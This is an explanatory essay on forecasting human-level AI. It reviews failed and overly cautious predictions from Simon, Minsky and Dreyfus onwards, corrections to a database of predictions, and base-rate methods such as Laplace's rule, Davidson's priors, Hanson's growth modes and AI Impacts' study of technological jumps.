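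The largest omission from the forecasts was learning from text. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and in doing so it picks up facts, grammar, programming and a good deal of reasoning. None of the main arguments of the late 2000s relied on this, including Kurzweil's, which involved brain scans, and Goertzel's, which involved an artificial baby. Asked in 2011 what milestone would mean that human-level AI was near, Legg named a machine that learned a very wide range of games from raw visual input and controls and applied its understanding of one game to another. By training on text, developers could skip much of what these approaches were meant to supply, because people had already written down so much of what they know.

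Legg's reasoning has still held up better than Kurzweil's, because machine learning produced the hard part without first needing advances in neuroscience, and it used learned networks of roughly the type Legg had in mind. Developers also returned to reinforcement learning to improve language models after their initial training, although Legg had expected it to be more central.

Moravec's observation that AI improves as researchers get more computing power was the part of the hardware argument that held up best. It doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, but using it to predict when human-level AI will arrive requires a separate measure of how much a given increase in computing power improves a program. If a machine passes Kurzweil's test by 2029, it will probably have been developed from the language models. That would bear out his date but lend little support to his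 2045 forecast, which assumes that engineers will by then understand brains well enough to merge them with machines.

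## The record of earlier predictions about AI

AI researchers began predicting dates for thinking machines in the 1950s, and most of those dates had passed by 2009. Sceptics often treat this history as a reason to ignore any new date. Its strength as evidence depends on what the early forecasters wrote, which the usual quotations sometimes distort, and on how people later chose which forecasts to collect.

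### What the early forecasters wrote

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, addressed a banquet of American operations researchers in Pittsburgh and made four predictions for the next ten years. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and it appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts of the other famous forecasts of that period. The last entry in the table comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

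| Forecast | Expected event | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed; arguably met by the 1990s |
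| Simon, 1957 | Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | 1967 | Missed on a strict reading; too vague to score on a loose one |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
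| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | End of the century | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Few compartments of intellect" remain beyond machines | "Within a generation", so by the late 1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied the quotation |
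| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |

Simon had little to extrapolate from. In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he warned that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". One learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. Another, which Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. He concluded that researchers now had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems that have no formula, such as drafting a company's policy on sick leave. In his most quoted sentence, he predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he gave no date more specific than "a visible future".

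Simon made his forecast about "any work" in a 1960 paper on whether machines would manage corporations, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that the forecast refers to human-level AI, because Simon went on to describe the jobs that people would keep. People would have a comparative advantage in these jobs, such as handling objects in rough surroundings, solving some unfamiliar problems and dealing with customers face to face. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) reads Simon's paper as an account of the machine-aided economy that later developed.

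The context qualifies Simon's forecast about employment much more than his forecast about ability. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so machines that could do every job might still leave some to people, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. But Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of doing every job within twenty years, and in 1980 they were far from that.

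Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was more careful in 1961 than in 1967. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. This had not happened when he died in 2016, but that does not make his forecast wrong, because he had said only that it might happen.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be genuine. In November 1970 Brad Darrach of *Life* magazine quoted him as promising that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", which would teach itself to genius level within a few more months. Minsky denied the words when he saw them in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called them made up in a 1997 book. Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of Shakey, the robot it describes, and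 portrays Shakey as fit to explore the Moon for months when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no source for that view earlier than 1981, so what Minsky expected in 1970 is unknown. It is fairest to leave the quotation out of the record.

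In 1959 Good guessed that the machine would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that someone built it within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more a baby Newton, which they could then educate and ask to design its successor. He estimated the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion. His argument did not indicate how long the lizard-level machine would take to build, and he offered the date as a guess, "for what it is worth".

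Vinge knew in 1993 that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out. A prediction of "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if people repeat it every year, so Vinge gave calendar dates, which he based largely on the growth of hardware. He also described a possible sign that the singularity was not coming: hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Performance did not level off on that schedule. His dates are not entirely consistent, because he wrote in his abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

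### Ninety-five dates in a database

A handful of famous quotations can't show whether forecasters in general do badly. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had assembled it by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

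Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median member's date. Some forecasters gave dates only for a weaker or a stronger kind of AI. Armstrong used those dates without correction because the database had roughly equal numbers of each kind.

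Rules for reducing a forecast to a single date can change what it appears to claim. The midpoint of Vinge's window is 2017, so a reader who saw only that date would think him wrong, although his window runs until 2030. "Within thirty years" is harder to convert, because it gives a date fifteen years ahead if treated as a range and thirty years ahead if treated as an end date. Armstrong read the surrounding text to decide such cases, and he and Kaj Sotala published the data so that others could make their own estimates.

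Forecasters most often predicted human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, a noticeable cluster but still a minority. A popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. Good's three dates were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, and Simon's 1960 prediction was 20 years ahead. In 2009, Legg gave a most likely year 16 years ahead and a mean 19 years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median answer in a 2023 survey of experts, 2047, is still about two decades away.

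Many people have predicted that human-level AI was twenty years away. That is a reason to be suspicious of new twenty-year forecasts, but it does not make them wrong. If human-level AI ever is twenty years away, well-informed forecasters will make the same prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the theory.

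They claimed that experts did no better than non-experts. The waiting times in the 62 expert predictions they counted followed nearly the same pattern as those in the 33 non-expert predictions and in the 15 predictions that had already failed.

### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The published data had no column showing who was an expert, but one column recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, and the other 33 did not.

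"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, either the forecaster's own or someone else's. AI researchers who gave reasons, such as Goertzel and Hutter, therefore counted as non-experts, while a journalist who quoted a researcher, such as the *Life* reporter Darrach, could count as an expert. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and two others appeared in both sets because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them. Repeated names of this kind made up a little over a tenth of the data.

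Armstrong then compared the waiting times again, using four groups based on what the forecasters did.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, contrary to the original finding. Predictions still favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but this tendency is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about it. Armstrong also saw it among other AI researchers, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". In that group, nearly as many predictions were for dates more than 75 years ahead.

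The corrected table shows who was optimistic, but comparing accuracy would require knowing when human-level AI will arrive. The correction does not affect the finding that experts disagreed widely, because that finding never depended on the column. Two experts' dates were often fifty years apart, which means at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason for doubting expert predictions about AI, which the mistake does not affect. Studies of expertise find that people develop good judgement on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting human-level AI has had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala added that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take but poor at predicting insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. They took its age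 as a hint that a solution was probably not near. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known cases in detail and concluded that explicit models tend to beat expert judgement and that experts are generally overconfident.

Nine years after Grace's discovery, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, still repeated the retracted claim that expert predictions "are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions".

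### How general the early optimism was

Muehlhauser found it exaggerated to say that the whole field of AI promised human-level machines and failed, and mostly wrong to say that it did so again in the 1980s. Optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973, but most publications of the period made no forecast. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field, was much more cautious than Simon. In 1961 he argued that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, which could be very hard for people to invent. Two years later he wrote that smarter-than-human machines were a long way off, if they ever came.

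At the 1961 discussion where Shannon spoke, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He said he was no expert on computers, and he remained unconvinced. In the first survey of the field, in 1972, most respondents also expected to wait more than twenty years.

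The boom of the early 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Investors overestimated the technology, but few people claimed that it would soon match the human mind. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three published individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computer power, and two were Moravec's. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues what would follow if they promised too much.

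This is good evidence that the field did not make the same promise twice, but weaker evidence that early researchers were privately sceptical. Muehlhauser found only one prominent AI scientist, Shannon, who clearly doubted rapid progress in the early 1960s, and a researcher who published no date may have been an optimist who saw no need to give one. Muehlhauser thought he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the question for more than forty hours at the time, but he acknowledged that nobody can now read the old arguments without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

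### Forecasts that were too cautious

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's predictions in a report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). He described how a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 1960, and added that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Soon afterwards, Seymour Papert of MIT arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game under his sentence about amateur chess. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) recounts Dreyfus's protest that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

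Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but he had made a prediction elsewhere in the report. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and said digital computers could handle the first two, rote association and simple formal systems such as draughts. They could handle the third, complex formal systems such as chess, only to a small extent, and could not handle the fourth, everyday language and ill-defined problems. He said significant progress in the last two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

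Dreyfus argued that whether a chess piece is in danger depends on the whole position, including whether other pieces are in danger. In his view, a program with a simple definition of danger would play crudely, while one that tried to take everything into account would reason in a circle, because each judgement depends on the others. People avoid this problem by leaving the definition vague until they need it, which he thought a digital computer could not do.

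Deep Blue was a digital computer, and so are the machines that run today's language models. Papert had already identified the main flaw in the argument, which was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all possible digital computers from the small machines of the first decade and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Muehlhauser nevertheless judged Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Programs made of handwritten rules did stall on language and vision. The methods that eventually worked resemble Shannon's proposal, which Dreyfus quoted with approval, for a machine in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. But they run as software on ordinary digital chips and did not need the new type of computer Dreyfus had in mind.

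A more recent group of forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their caution easier to measure. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

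Three other questions concerned scores on standard AI tests.

| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
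| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. Events with a probability of 2.3% also happen sometimes. Still, the results suggest that these forecasters, and the superforecasters most of all, were too confident that AI would progress slowly over three years.

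The participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI soon. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and AI reached 80.9%. On Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking contests, they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They underestimated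 revenue most, forecasting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected rapid progress could therefore be too cautious about its effects, although the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem was only about a third of what they had forecast.

### Which forecasts reach the record

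People remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. Popular histories of AI include Simon's ten-year prediction about chess but mostly leave out Shannon's doubts. Databases of predictions also favor bold forecasts, because their compilers find what others have quoted. This is presumably how Darrach's article entered Armstrong and Sotala's data, even though Minsky denied making the prediction it attributed to him.

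People who compile forecasts also look for them among people they know. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of the database and found that about 70% came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. (Muehlhauser lists 29 others, which would bring the total to 75, but a total of 65 and a share of 70% both require 19.) The contractors who began the collection worked with MIRI, whose co-founder Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist group. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have produced different dates.

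Vague forecasts cannot be scored. Only 95 of the 257 predictions in the original database had a usable date, so any study of timing leaves out the other 63%. That excludes people who think the arrival of human-level AI cannot be dated, and people who write only that it may come, as Minsky did in 1961.

The most serious distortion in the record comes from leaving out forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. Suppose that a hundred people each named a different year from 2001 to 2100, and that human-level AI will arrive in 2050. At the end of 2026, the only forecasts with known results would be the 26 whose dates had passed, and all of them would have been too early. The correct forecast and the fifty that were too late would not yet be in the record. Until human-level AI arrives, every expired forecast of it will have been premature, however good the forecasters are. Forecasts that were too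 cautious show up only for narrower goals that AI has already reached, such as winning at chess or at the mathematics olympiad.

### What the misses imply for a new forecast

The early failures show that an eminent researcher's confidence is poor evidence of a date. Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, knew as much about AI as anyone alive, yet his ten-year prediction for chess took forty years to come true. These failures are much weaker evidence that a particular new date is wrong. If people tend to name a date twenty years ahead whatever the state of the technology, hearing one more such date should not move our own estimate much in either direction. Conversable Economist similarly concludes that the 1957 speech does not prove later optimism unfounded, but suggests that the people most excited by a field may underestimate its difficulties.

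The record of earlier predictions is useful for judging a forecaster's reasoning. Simon generalised from a few programs that did well on small, tidy problems. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, described the same mistake in machine translation, where researchers quickly solved many problems and did not notice that these were the easiest ones. Dreyfus, who doubted AI, went wrong by treating the limits of the machines he knew as limits of all digital computers. Forecasters who expect human-level AI because of high test scores should therefore explain why the remaining work is no harder than the tests, and those who doubt AI should explain why a present weakness will last.

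Failed predictions also differ in whether they were wrong about timing or about what computers could do. Three of Simon's four predictions for 1967 arguably came true later, so he was badly wrong about timing but right about what computers could do. Dreyfus described the programs of 1965 accurately but was wrong about what digital computers could ever do. Simon's error about timing therefore doesn't show that machines will never do a particular thing.

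Recent accuracy does not show whose long-range forecast to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did best on the short-term questions did not share a consistent view of the long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected it later.

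## Base rates: what comparable cases suggest

Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust, so some researchers set the forecasters' reasons aside and count comparable cases. A base rate is how often something has happened among such cases, and the set of cases is the reference class. Psychologists call this approach the outside view, while the inside view works from the details of the case at hand. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they usually finished such work, so they would have forecast better by relying on their past experience than on their plans.

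Human-level AI has no such record. Nobody had built it by 2009, so its past frequency was zero, but zero is a poor forecast for something people are trying hard to build. Forecasting from past frequency would also have ruled out the aeroplane in 1902.

### From years of failure to a probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n real failures and no successes, the chance of success at the next attempt is 1/(n+2).

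To apply the rule to AI, treat each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as one attempt. By 2009 there had been 53 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 55. The chance of failing in every one of the next m years is

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it. The chance of success at some point in those m years is what remains, m/(n+m+1). With n = 53 and m = 10, that is 10/64, or 15.6%. Counting in months instead of years barely changes the result, which becomes 120/757, or 15.9%.

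The rule's initial estimates are too high. Before any failures have been recorded, it gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Simon was less optimistic in 1960, when he allowed twenty years.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) keeps Laplace's method but replaces its 50% chance of success in the first year with 1/F. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next m years is then m/(F−1+n+m). A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 10/362, or 2.8%, for the decade after 2009. The table shows the result for several starting points.

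| Chance in the first year | Chance of 53 years without success | Chance of success in the ten years after 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.9% | 15.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 48% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 65% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 300 | 85% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.9% |

The answers differ because 53 failures would greatly surprise someone who put the yearly chance of success at 1 in 2, but would hardly surprise someone who put it at 1 in 300. The first estimate falls to 1 in 55, which is still higher than the second, which falls only to 1 in 353.

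The middle column also helps us choose between starting points. Suppose someone in 1956 had thought Laplace's start and the 1-in-300 start equally credible. By 2009, the failures would have made the 1-in-300 start 46 times as credible as Laplace's, and the combined forecast for the next decade would be 3.0%. By this reasoning, 15.6% is too high for a pure base rate, although we can't distinguish 1 in 300 from 1 in 1,000 with any confidence from the record.

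Davidson chose the range for the first-year chance, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, by considering broader classes of technology, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build and developments that transform work and society. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 means roughly even odds of success within the first 300 years. Davidson admits that these choices are highly subjective, and they affect the result more than anything else in the model.

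Davidson estimated the probability that, by the end of 2036, a program would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Given 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives 20% and the 1-in-300 start gives 4%. But calendar years are a poor measure of effort, since the field was tiny in 1956 and enormous by 2020. Davidson therefore also counted attempts as percentage increases in the total research done so far. For example, a decade in which the total doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 researcher-years contains as many attempts as the whole period in which it doubled from 50,000 to 100,000.

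Counting in this way raised the central estimate from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI systems raised it to 15%, because Davidson expected computing power to grow very fast. Davidson then combined the methods, assigned an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

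In a comment under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's explanation of the model, one reader called the model "useless" because research has no clear first trial to assign a probability to. The reader is right that research doesn't consist of separate trials. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to build a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, and that another method with similar inputs would give similar results. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These give lower probabilities of AGI in the early decades but similar ones for 2036, because they don't assume that a particular number of the achievements were complete by 2020.

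Decades of failure are only weak evidence that success isn't near. If another ten years pass without human-level AI, the probability Laplace's rule gives for the following decade falls only from 15.6% to 13.5%. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. The failed predictions of the 1960s aren't enough to justify such a low figure.

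### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) took as his reference class the few occasions on which economic growth had sped up permanently, and used them mainly to ask how fast the economy would grow after the next great change. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, output grows exponentially within each era and switches to a much faster rate when a new era begins.

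| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | None given |
| Foraging | World output | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

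The precision of Hanson's forecast depends on the choice of curve. He also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It split the industrial era into two stages, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. This made two of the past speed-ups much smaller, so the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

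The 6.3-year doubling time is also an estimate of where industrial growth was heading, since the economy was doubling about every 15 years at the time. In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial mode becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020, when output doubles about every 12.5 years. World output now doubles only about every 25 years, so the economy has not followed the curve that produced the estimate of one to two weeks.

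In June 2008 Hanson presented a simpler version in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The number of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, farming output every 900 years and industrial output every 15 years, so growth sped up about 250 times with the move to farming and 60 times with the move to industry. He concluded that the economy would next double every week to a month, and gave the same range in a blog post that June. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of three weeks to three months. Either range would be a fast takeoff on Christiano's test.

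Hanson connected the next transition with AI because wages account for about two-thirds of income. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so a revolution in any one of them could not multiply total growth. Machines that replaced human labour could change the whole economy, even if they never became cleverer than people, because factories can copy a machine far faster than parents can raise and educate a child.

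Hanson's evidence about timing was weaker. The economy doubled about nine times under foraging and seven under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, a transition was already overdue. Brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era lasts as many doublings, the next transition would come around 2075. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but placed the change to industrial growth forty years later. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

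Only two of these transitions took place between human economies. The third comparison uses the size of animal brains, which isn't a measure of output. Nobody recorded output for most of the period, so economists estimated it from population, and only two estimates cover everything before 10,000 BC. With so few cases, one unusual transition would change the forecast greatly. Hanson wrote in 2008 that we would be fools to expect every pattern to continue, but that it was "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within a century, which is about as much as two or three cases can support.

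### How often technology jumps

A larger set of cases addresses the narrower question of how often progress in a technology leaps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts collected them for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) because such leaps bear on whether AI might pass the human level suddenly. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump and offered the public payment for good suggestions. They then looked for measures with enough historical data, such as the longest bridge span or the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

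The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and rises by two units a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would normally take a hundred years, so the invention put the measure 95 years ahead of the trend. The group called a jump substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. It called a jump robust if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that nobody could plausibly have extended it to the new point.

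The study found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
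| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

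*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 32% of the trends it examined had at least one large, robust jump. An average trend had such a jump in 0.1% of years, which would be about a 1% chance over a decade. But the jumps were so large that they made up 14% of all progress in those trends. The yearly rate estimates how likely a jump is in a particular period. The 14% figure is more relevant to takeoff because it estimates how likely a given level, such as the human level, is to fall inside a jump, whenever AI reaches it.

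Both figures come from a search for jumps, so they are not ordinary frequencies. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that its sample was probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. It treated the results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The cases also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three closely related trends in crossing the Atlantic, and defining more trends of that kind could raise the count. The count could also be too low, because the researchers examined certain trends for only short periods and may have missed some jumps.

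The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to past data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the size of British warships better. That hyperbola reaches infinite size by the late 1860s, but about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

A technology can also jump on one measure without becoming much more useful overall. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per pound, but not clearly in its cost. In the study, product features such as size and speed had 4.6 substantial jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The base rate of sudden gains on one AI test would therefore be a poor guide to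 how often AI's usefulness to the economy jumps.

Grace's account of the 1919 flight suggests how steady improvement can produce a sudden result. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, all those gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic crossing record at once. AI could behave similarly if it had to master nearly every part of a research job before a company could hand the job over to it. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, jumped by even ten years' worth of progress, but two trends are too few to establish a rule for AI.

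A jump also doesn't necessarily begin a period of faster progress. Egyptian pyramids went from 62.5 metres at Djoser to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The 1987 superconductor, by contrast, came with a rise in the rate of progress from about 0.4 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Before the study was complete, AI Impacts judged the default chance of a jump in AI to be "quite low". Afterwards, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had previously believed, though still not very common.

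### Which cases are comparable

Forecasts that apply Laplace's rule use years of AI research as their reference class, while Hanson uses economic eras and AI Impacts uses technologies. Each choice produces a different kind of forecast, and people can choose the class that gives the answer they already favour. In 2010 Yudkowsky called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis".

Yudkowsky gave three examples of classes in which the singularity could be placed. A commenter on the forum where he wrote had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said had never come true. Hanson put it among economic transitions such as the start of farming, a comparison that suggests very fast growth shared across the world. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the arrival of human designers alongside natural selection.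 In that class, anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before looks foolish. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards which class was right.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for the students' essays because each new essay was about as similar to the earlier ones as those were to each other. He compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Farming, the origin of life and religious prophecy differ greatly from one another and from AI, and no one has shown that they come from one barrel. Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's warning, in the 2008 blog post, to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception, because he thought it discouraged people from examining the differences that mattered.

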